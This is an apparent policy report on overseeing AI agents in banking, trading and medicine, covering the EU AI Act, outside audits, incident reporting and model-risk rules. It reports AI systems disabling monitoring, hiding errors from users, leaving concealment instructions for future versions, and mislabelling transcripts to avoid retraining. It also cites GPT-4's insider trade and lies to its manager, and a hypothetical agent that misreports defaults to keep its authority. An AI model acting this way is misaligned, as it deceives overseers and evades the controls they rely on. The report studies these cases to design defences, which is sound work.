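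The trial does not show which part of the help worked. It was also a favourable test of machine review, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and there was no particular reason to expect the three rating models to make the same ones. A bank should test its second system on mistakes the first has actually made. It should also find out whether officers check less carefully when they see a green light, since people can be as prone to automation bias with the second system as with the first.

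To guard against deception, the second system should work from the original records and be unable to exchange messages with the first. It should not know how its verdicts will affect either system, because some AI judges readily mislabelled transcripts to protect a model from retraining.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists credit scoring, medicine and public administration among the areas where such systems occur. *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires providers (the companies that develop these systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

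The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. The article also names automation bias and requires the provider to enable them to "remain aware" of it. It requires two people to verify a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, with exceptions for policing and border control.

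*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that this awareness duty falls on the provider, although some causes of automation bias lie with the organisation that uses the system. A software company can display a warning, but it can't give a bank's officers more time or protect them from blame. The Act separately requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. The Pakistani trial suggests that awareness alone would not be enough, since its doctors had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice. But the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have kept them from doing even worse.

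Enforcement is also difficult. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator has to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and Laux and Ruschemeier note that this is often impossible to establish. They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. Planted cases would also help, because whoever prepares them knows the right answer.

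These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the original general start date as 2 August 2026 and lists access to essential services among the uses covered from December 2027.

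Regulators have not yet settled what they will accept as proof of effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that the bank has a reviewer and a stop button, but measuring how many errors she catches requires a test with known errors.

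## Outside audit and incident reporting

A bank can't test its AI supplier with planted errors, as it can its own officers. The bank did not see the developer train the model, has only the test results the developer chose to release, and may not notice when an update changes the model's behaviour. Hospitals and public agencies that buy AI systems have the same problem.

Training is especially hard to check from outside. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A bank testing the finished model might have found no trace of this. Outsiders know about it because OpenAI published the finding.

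Often the bank buys its loan system from a supplier that built it on a developer's model. The supplier can be honest about its own work and still know very little about how the model was trained.

### What to ask the supplier for

The bank has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so it should make its requests then.

| Request | A useful answer | An answer of little use |
|---|---|---|
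| Test results | Failure counts from runs with the bank's own instructions, tools and permissions | A score on a public benchmark |
| Notice of model changes | A date, a description of the change and time to repeat the tests | A promise of continuous improvement |
| Access for independent testers | Testers chosen by the bank may run their own cases and report what they could not examine | A summary of a report by testers the supplier chose |
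| Incidents at other customers | What happened, in which version, and whether anyone has tested the fix | A statement that no customer lost money |

The EU's AI Act helps a little with the first request. It requires developers of general-purpose models to give the companies that build on them documentation of each model's capabilities and limits. That documentation goes to the supplier, so the bank's contract should require the supplier to pass it on.

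After a refusal, the bank can still buy the system and use it only for advice. At that level of authority, the bank needed only about 120 checked decisions of its own, and it depends least on the supplier's claims.

### Who checks the developers

Governments and developers have set up several arrangements for checking what a customer cannot.

| Arrangement | Who checks the developer | What they can see | What can follow from a bad finding |
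|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The European Commission, and outside evaluators the developer appoints | The developer's risk reports and, if the Commission demands it, the model and its source code | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model |
| California's SB 53 | State officials | Safety plans, incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
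| Illinois's SB 315 | Auditors, every year from 2028 | No audit has taken place yet | No audit has taken place yet |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Chiefly METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | A public report |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Four outside organisations | Selected models, records and staff | Published findings, with confidential material removed |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator working with each company | Whatever the company agrees to show | The company's own board committee has to see that the problem is fixed |

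The European arrangement is the strongest on paper. Developers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code requires them to assess four systemic risks, including loss of control. Signatories also agree to bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The European Commission's powers to investigate and fine developers date only from 2 August 2026, so there is little experience of how it will use them.

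An assessment can satisfy the Code and still rest on weak tests. Uuk and colleagues recommend that regulators prioritise tests of whether a model deceives anyone over tests that rely on its answers to questions about itself, because it may have memorised the right answers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety plan, but not to undergo an outside audit. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count as such an incident, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more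 than $1 billion in damage. A loan system that misled a bank's committee would fall far short of that threshold.

Starting in 2028, annual audits under Illinois's SB 315 will close part of the gap. Their value will depend on what the auditors measure. An audit against a developer's own safety plan can show whether the developer followed the plan, but the plan may be too weak.

California has also turned to older laws. In November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which he called one of at least 80 incidents. The claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and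 give up any profits from the risky ones. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and cooperative, and no court has yet tested the allegations. Still, even a state with subpoena powers may struggle to get details, so customers should write their rights to information into the contract.

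### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to under the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Each company monitors its own models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether it works, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The accord sets no common test method and provides for no government-appointed auditor. A company that ignored a bad finding would break its promise but face no legal penalty under the accord itself.

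Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this. Outside testers have usually examined a model shortly before its public release, but the Hugging Face attack came much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that can't be checked by testing the finished model, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it.

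Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun work under such an arrangement. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is the only evaluator with these rights so far. Organisations on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers do narrower reviews and need its permission to publish. A buyer who hears that "independent evaluators" examined a model should therefore ask which tier they were on.

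OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the terms OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. A six-person team from Apollo Research is spending four months at OpenAI examining whether training rewards models for undermining controls, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the rules in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

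Critics doubt that this is enough. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that assessors may ask to speak to more staff. By December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)).

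Outside evaluators can find serious faults even with limited access. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

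According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. METR's earlier catalogue of 44 incidents included no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring. A bank can no longer assume that its supplier's monitoring will catch everything the model does.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

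The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The model had reportedly behaved deceptively and exceeded its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI's decision to hold back a product launch is some evidence that internal testing can work, because a company that ignored its own results would be unlikely to do that. But outsiders could see only whether the model was released. They could not check what the tests consisted of, how often the model failed, or what failure rate would have been acceptable. They also could not rule out other reasons for the delay.

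Outsiders also hear more about the models a company holds back than about those that narrowly pass its tests. Suppose a developer holds back any model that exceeds its authority in more than 2 per cent of test runs. The public may learn of a model that does so in 3 per cent of runs, while one that does so in 1.9 per cent goes on sale without comment. At that rate, a loan system making 100,000 decisions a year would exceed its authority 1,900 times a year if its work resembled the tests.

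A bank whose loan system runs on the earlier GPT-6 Astra therefore has reason to ask its supplier how that model did in the same tests. If the fault came from a training method that both models share, withdrawing the newer one does not protect the bank.

A developer that shelves a model's public release can still use the model for its own work, and Apollo expects some of the most severe risks to arise during internal use. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. State officials may therefore learn things about an unreleased model that customers don't know.

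### Reports from other users

Incident reports are most valuable for faults too rare for one user to recognise. Suppose 50 banks use the same loan system, each makes 100,000 loans a year, and a fault misdirects one loan in 100,000. Each bank can expect one case a year and will probably put it down to bad luck. Between them, the banks have about one case a week. Even if staff notice and report only a fifth of these, a shared reporting system will receive about ten reports a year, and the third report will arrive after about four months on average.

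Banks will not get this information through official channels. Developers send their reports to the Commission or to California, and California will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Most faults in a loan system are also too small to require a report. Banks would have to set up their own system for sharing reports, or have the supplier collect them and pass them on to all its customers.

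A useful report would identify the model version, the task, the permissions and what stopped the failure. It should also cover near misses. Each bank needs to supply its total number of decisions so that the pool can calculate a failure rate.

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In September OpenAI published a framework under which it would disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain". A contract could require the developer to report any incident involving the version the bank uses within, say, five days, and to explain it more fully later.

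Even strict deadlines can't make reporting fully reliable. Uuk and colleagues point out that in the most severe cases nobody may detect the incident, trace it to its cause or recover from it. A year without reported incidents can therefore mean that the system is safe or that its deceptions went undetected.

### A safety case for the loan system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given use of a system is acceptably safe. It organizes test results, caps, drills and outside reports, which are otherwise hard to judge together. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants, and OpenAI describes its embedded assessments as a complement to its own safety cases. The format helps critics because it ties each piece of evidence to a stated claim that they can challenge.

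Suppose the bank wants its system to release small business loans, with officers reviewing them afterwards. The main claim is that misdirected loans will cost no more than $100,000 a year on average.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The system misdirects at most 1 loan in 800 | 2,400 sound decisions in a row, checked against original documents | Few of those loans came from a recession |
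| Officers catch at least 60 per cent of misdirected loans in time | Results from planted cases | Officers have learned to recognise planted cases |
| The system can lose no more than $3 million between staff checks | Technicians tried to exceed the cap in the payment software and failed | The system can use a second account |
| Staff can stop the system and take over | A drill on an ordinary working day | Experienced officers have left since |
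| The system will behave in use as it did when people checked it | Notice of model changes, hidden random checks and outside reports on its training | An update, or a system that behaves differently when unwatched |

If there are 100,000 loans a year and each failure that isn't caught in time costs $2,000, the first two claims together imply an expected loss of at most $100,000 a year.

The weakest step is the assumption that the system will keep behaving as it did under observation, because every figure above it depends on this and the bank has the least evidence for it. An update alone can make it false. If officers make 5,000 blind decisions a year, they need almost six months to collect 2,400. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, they can collect at most 1,250 on any one version. Even if all 1,250 are clean, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 417, and the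 expected loss as high as $192,000. The bank could keep each version longer, check more decisions, or require the system to get approval again after every update.

Deception is harder to allow for. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the system will behave differently when unwatched this year and lose the full $3 million before anyone stops it. This adds $150,000 to the expected loss, which is more than the bank set out to tolerate in total. Lowering the cap to $1 million would reduce that to $50,000. The committee controls the cap directly, but it can't measure the probability of deception, and outside evaluators can only give it reasons to raise or lower its estimate.

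Whoever writes the case will want it to succeed, especially if they are the supplier. The committee should therefore pay someone else to look for a step in the argument that fails, and show them the evidence as well as the argument.

### What audits can miss

Developers often pay the outside evaluators who assess them. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they assess. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for an evaluation, and that the two companies also run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

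An audit can still be useful when the developer pays for it, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. The bank should find out whether the developer can end the contract after a bad report and how much other work the evaluator might lose. Evaluators face less pressure when they have funding from other sources. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profit organisations that would use their own funds.

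Secrecy is sometimes justified, because training details could help a rival or a criminal, and evaluators can leak them or lose them to hackers. The evaluator METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. These risks are a good reason to keep evidence from the public, but they only weakly support keeping it from every auditor. When an auditor has to leave something out, such as internal use, it is important that the auditor has the right to say so. Readers can then allow for the omission, when they might otherwise assume that the auditor looked everywhere.

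Auditors also have too much to read. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Sampling partly solves this if the auditors choose the records themselves, since a sample picked by the developer wouldn't reliably show what the rest contain. If auditors draw 300 of a model's records at random and find no deception, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the records contain deception they would recognise.

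Outside audits are hardest for small users to afford. Auditing a loan system for $500,000 a year makes no sense for a bank trying to prevent $100,000 in losses, but 50 banks with the same system could share the audit for $10,000 each. The shared audit could cover the model, its training and the supplier's monitoring. Each bank would still have to test its own permissions and reviewers, because these differ between banks.

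A model that recognises the developer's tests may recognise an auditor's too. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Embedded evaluators can partly address this by examining records of training and ordinary internal work, where the model had less reason to think it was being tested. Those records help only if they are complete, and agents have already experimented with falsifying theirs. An auditor should therefore compare the records with network traffic or payment records that the model could not edit.

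## Finance: lending and trading

Banks had auditors, payment records and limits on traders long before they had AI agents. They also follow rules for checking the models they use to lend and trade. Most of those rules date from when a model could be wrong but could not mislead the people checking it.

### How much authority AI has in finance

In finance, the older AI systems have the most authority. A credit scorecard is a statistical model that estimates an applicant's chance of default from their income, debts and payment history. Lenders have let scorecards decide routine applications for decades. Similar models decline suspicious card payments in a fraction of a second, and trading algorithms place orders faster than anyone could approve them. Many of these systems make individual decisions alone, and a person reviews a decision only if someone complains. But their abilities are narrow.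 A scorecard, for example, can't send an email or write the yearly report on its own performance.

Language-model agents can do both, but so far firms have given them much less authority. The best figures come from a survey that the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed agents.

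| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Nearest level of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% | Advises |
| Act, with a person's approval for certain actions | 22% | Proposes and a person approves |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% | Decides, with or without a later review |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | Decides alone, or nearly |

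The shares overlap because one firm may have several agents. The 46 per cent figure is the hardest to interpret because an agent that acts within predefined rules might be sorting invoices or freezing accounts. But no more than 9 per cent of firms expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year.

These are shares of firms, and the share of decisions could be quite different. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the ten largest respondents ran 62 per cent of the systems that firms rated as highly material. If one of those ten let an agent approve loans, the survey's percentages would hardly change, but many borrowers would be affected.

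The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* found little sign of advanced AI in credit decisions, insurance underwriting or core trading. Firms thought such systems too unpredictable and too hard to interpret for that work. The committee expected the risks to grow, possibly fast, as the technology improved. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that agents mostly recommended purchases while people still paid, but that companies were working to automate payment. In trading, firms mainly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

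The use of agents may be more advanced in fraud work. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office work as existing uses. An agent that detects fraud may only raise an alert for a person to investigate, however. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their local affiliates and found that 30 per cent of the firms used agents, in some cases for trading-related work.

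A bank whose loan agent releases money by itself is therefore well ahead of common practice, and few of its competitors have experience it can learn from.

### GPT-4 and the insider tip

The best-known test of an AI trader is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 Apollo Research had OpenAI's GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio for an invented firm, with tools to read messages, look up market data and place trades. Its manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed better results, and the model's own search for good trades failed. Then a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading.

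GPT-4 made the trade in about three-quarters of runs. Although nobody had told it to lie, its report to the manager gave some other reason, such as market trends, in roughly nine out of ten of those runs. It usually kept to that explanation when the manager asked directly whether it had known of the merger.

Apollo then varied the conditions. The model made the trade less often when it was under less pressure, when it was more likely to be caught and when its instructions discouraged illegal acts. Removing the private space in which the model reasoned before acting did not end the deception.

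This test made every honest option look like failure, as did the later tests that Summerfield and colleagues criticised. GPT-4's rates also don't show how the models a bank would buy in 2026 would behave. The closest recent evidence is the simulated fraud case run by Lynch and colleagues, in which models differed widely. A bank that wants to know how its own trading agent would respond to a tip needs to test it with a new scenario and the agent's real instructions.

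It also needs a way to catch the agent misbehaving once it is in use, and it can borrow one from the policing of human traders. Compliance staff compare the time of a trade with the messages the trader had received and the date of the announcement, rather than relying on his explanation for the trade. The same comparison would have exposed GPT-4 however well it lied, as long as it could not edit the records of its messages and trades.

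### Four million dollars of hidden defaults

Suppose a lender has $1 billion of small business loans outstanding and loses 40 per cent of every loan that defaults. This year 3 per cent of that amount defaults, so the lender loses $12 million. Its committee would take away the lending agent's authority if defaults passed 2.5 per cent. The agent, which writes the performance report, classes a third of the defaulted loans as "restructuring" and reports a default rate of 2 per cent. The committee sees losses of $8 million, which is $4 million less than the true figure, and renews the agent's authority.

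That money was lost before the agent wrote anything, so the new harm comes from what the committee does next. If it lends another $1 billion on the same terms, its interest rates will cover losses of 0.8 per cent when the true figure is 1.2 per cent, leaving it short by a further $4 million. It will also have set aside too little to cover losses on its existing loans.

Several existing controls could uncover this, at very different times.

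| Control | When it would find the hidden loans | How it could miss them |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on payments | Never | No payment broke a cap |
| Monthly monitoring | Within about a month | Staff use the agent's own default rate |
| Yearly validation of the system | Within a year | The agent chooses the files, or validators skip restructured loans |
| Audit of the accounts | A few months after the year ends | Auditors accept the restructuring category |
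| Supervisor's examination | Up to 18 months later in the US | Examiners rely on the bank's reports |
| The loans' final due dates | Perhaps three years later | The agent extends the loans again |

Monthly monitoring is by far the fastest way to find the hidden loans, but only if the lender checks each loan. The hidden loans are 1 per cent of the book, so the missing instalments are about 1 per cent of what the lender expects to collect. Late payers and early repayments could easily mask a gap of that size in the total. A list from the payment system of every loan with no payment for 90 days would show each hidden loan.

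Validators who work from a sample can also find the hidden defaults. If the average loan is $50,000, the book holds 20,000 loans and the agent has hidden 200 defaults among them. A random sample of 300 files has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If the restructuring category holds 250 loans, 200 of them in default, a random sample of three files from that category has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. A validator who asks which categories the default rate excludes can therefore find the problem very quickly.

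Many firms may not check, since only about half of those in the UK survey reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that, for highly material systems from outside suppliers, 81 per cent relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms. Some of these firms will still match loans with payments in their ordinary bookkeeping, which would expose the agent.

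If 50 such lenders used the same agent and it did the same at each, they would together have $50 billion in loans and $200 million in hidden losses. No single lender would be in danger, since $4 million is only 4 per cent of its capital if it holds $100 million. Comparison with other lenders is normally a useful check, but here it would falsely reassure each committee, because its rivals would also report 2 per cent. Sharing a model also makes simultaneous failure more likely, because once one lender found the hidden loans, the other 49 might have to correct their accounts and tighten their lending in the same few weeks.

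Lenders can miss bad loans even when no AI is involved. The Bank of England's committee discussed the defaults of Tricolor and First Brands in 2025 and of Market Financial Solutions, a mortgage lender partly funded by private credit, in February 2026. It saw recurring weaknesses, including poor underwriting standards, opacity and overly optimistic valuations. An AI agent that slants its reports would add to a problem that investors already struggle to detect.

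### What the model-risk rules require

From 2011, large American banks checked their models under guidance called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). In the new guidance, validators examine a model's design and assumptions, compare its output with what later happened, and monitor whether it still performs as customers and markets change. The bank also keeps an inventory of its models and arranges "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with skill, independence and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

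These are sensible ways to check a lending agent too, but a footnote leaves generative and agentic AI out of scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the guidance, banks should use their own risk management to decide what controls such systems need. The agencies also expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The lender with a $1 billion loan book would probably fall outside it because of both its size and its use of an AI agent.

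Supervisors will not criticize even a large bank with an ordinary scorecard merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models among the documents the agencies withdrew. The agencies plan to ask the industry for information on generative and agentic models, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026). In November 2025, by contrast, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk guidelines that expressly cover agents.

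Extending the American guidance to agents would help, but some of its methods work only on models that behave the same way whether or not they are being checked. A credit scorecard, for example, gives an applicant the same score whether a validator or a loan officer enters the data.

| Control | With a scorecard | With an agent that may mislead its validator |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the design | The formula on paper is the formula in use | The agent's explanations may not match what it does |
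| Tests before use | Same data, same score | The agent may recognise the test |
| Comparison with other models | Exposes a fault that the others lack | Fails if the others run on the same base model |
| Inventory | Records what the model is for | Must also record everything the agent could act on |
| Comparison with outcomes | Shows when the model's estimates are off | Still works, if the outcomes come from records the agent cannot edit |
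| Limits on payments and trades | Cap the loss | Still work, if separate software enforces them |

Effective challenge is a partial safeguard. It provides independent experts with authority, which the committee lacked when it renewed the agent, but these experts can be as wrong as the committee if the agent supplies their evidence.

Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that people may be unable to express an agent's decision rule in human concepts. Nobody could then fully specify the agent's aims or verify them from outside, and misalignment would become undetectable. Even if he is right, the lender in the example only needs to know which borrowers have stopped paying, and the payment system records that. His argument is stronger for trading, where no record shows what an honest agent would have earned in the same market.

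### Knight Capital and the value of a hard limit

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to an order the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued the following year, Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, a setting meant for the new software activated old code instead. That code no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders, and Knight's system made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

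Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which made those servers run the old code too.

The trading was fast enough to do the damage without any deception. The emails were accurate, and the trades were visible. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so a control that blocked further orders after a $10 million loss would have cut the total by perhaps 98 per cent. Knight had set limits on its exposure but had not connected them to the server that was sending the orders.

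A hard limit of this kind works just as well on an agent that lies, but it is much less effective against harm that builds up slowly. Suppose a bank's software stops any trading agent that loses $50,000 in a day. An agent that misdirects $10,000 a day would never reach that limit, but would cost the bank $2.5 million over 250 trading days. A yearly loss limit would catch some of this, though such gradual losses may look much like an ordinary bad year.

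Exchanges have their own limits. In the US, all share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent, the market closes until the next day. Price bands can also pause trading in a single share. These halts work even if nobody knows why prices are falling. But a market-wide halt would not have saved Knight, because the index barely moved on the morning the firm ruined itself.

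Halts may matter more if many firms' agents react to news in the same way. Breeden warns that agents could amplify a market fall, especially if their objectives drift from those their firms gave them. The Bank is studying this in simulations and considering whether markets need a "kill switch" to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A switch aimed only at AI would require exchanges to know which orders come from agents. For payments, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post by Bank of England staff on the Bank Underground blog, suggests requiring wallets that agents control to be registered, capping what agents may spend, and creating a power to cut them off in an emergency.

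Agents could also do harm together while each stays within its own limits. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising. Each bank's controls would show normal trading, so only someone who sees orders from several firms, such as an exchange or a regulator, could spot the pattern.

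### Whether existing rules are enough

British regulators mostly say that existing rules are enough. Legal 500 reports that in October 2026 the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee that the regulator's priority was to use the powers it has. Later that month the FCA and three other regulators stated that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the deploying organisation's responsibility. In November Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, pointed out that finance has always had to deal with people who act for others while pursuing their own aims. He asked for better governance and transparency but no new regulations.

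A bank already assumes that traders may lie about their losses, so it has other people settle their trades and makes them take holidays, during which a colleague may discover what they have been hiding. It can treat an AI agent with the same suspicion. But unlike a trader, an agent may work at 50 banks at once, and the threat of a fine or prison gives it no reason to be honest unless its training happened to make it care about punishment.

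International bodies have also avoided imposing new obligations. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in 2026. Its 12 practices for boards and senior managers are intended as a reference, not an international standard. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, one way the FSB proposes to address the limits of human review is to have AI monitor AI. This works only to the extent that the monitoring system doesn't share the faults of the system it monitors.

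In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee said that the "wait-and-see approach" of the Bank of England and the FCA exposed the public to potentially serious harm (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). By June, Breeden was saying that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. Reuters' *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* (2026) called this a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were sufficient. In November the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to align and control agents, individually and in groups.

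The two sides are partly talking about different things. Holding a bank responsible for its agent gives the bank a reason to check the agent, and the tools for detecting hidden defaults are old and cheap. Existing rules could be enough for that case if supervisors insisted that default figures come from payment records.

They are weaker where the harm falls outside the bank. The Financial Policy Committee noted in March that a firm deciding whether to use agents may not take into account the harm to others from more payment fraud or sharper market swings. The same is true of the 50 lenders. None of them would sensibly spend more than a few million dollars a year to guard against losing $4 million, and none can see the other 49 lenders' books. A supervisor can see all 50, and the $200 million of hidden losses across them gives it a reason to check.

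## Medicine: prescribing and triage

If an AI system decides which patients a doctor sees, someone has to look for the ones it wrongly turned away. A lender can find hidden defaults in its payment records, but a clinic has no such record of patients who should have seen a doctor and didn't, and any harm may appear only months later.

### How far AI systems decide in care

Most medical AI still advises, but a few systems have more authority.

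| Use | What the system settles | Nearest level of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke alerts from brain scans | Which scans a specialist hears about early | Advises |
| Prescription renewals in Utah, first phase | Whether to propose a renewal or refer the patient to a doctor | Proposes and a person approves |
| Insurers' approval of treatment in California | Approvals, but not refusals on medical grounds | Decides alone on approvals, advises on refusals |
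| Screening for diabetic eye disease | Whether the patient needs an eye specialist | Decides alone |

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. No clinician has to interpret the photographs, so the system has wide authority, but only over whether a patient has more than mild disease. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it detected about 87 per cent of those who did and missed roughly one in eight.

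Software usually has less authority in triage, or sorting patients by urgency, than in prescribing. Stroke software alerts a specialist to a suspicious scan, but the scan also stays in the radiologist's ordinary queue. If the software misses a stroke, the patient is still diagnosed, but later, when the radiologist reads the scan.

Insurers' use of AI is more contentious because refusals save them money. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed clinician may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, began testing AI-assisted approval in six states in January 2026. A clinician must also confirm each refusal in that test, but Medicare pays the technology companies a share of the spending they prevent, so they have a reason to favour refusals.

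### Utah's renewal pilot

Utah has published unusually detailed terms for letting an AI system do more than give advice. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed the previous October, the state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months against Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews existing prescriptions.

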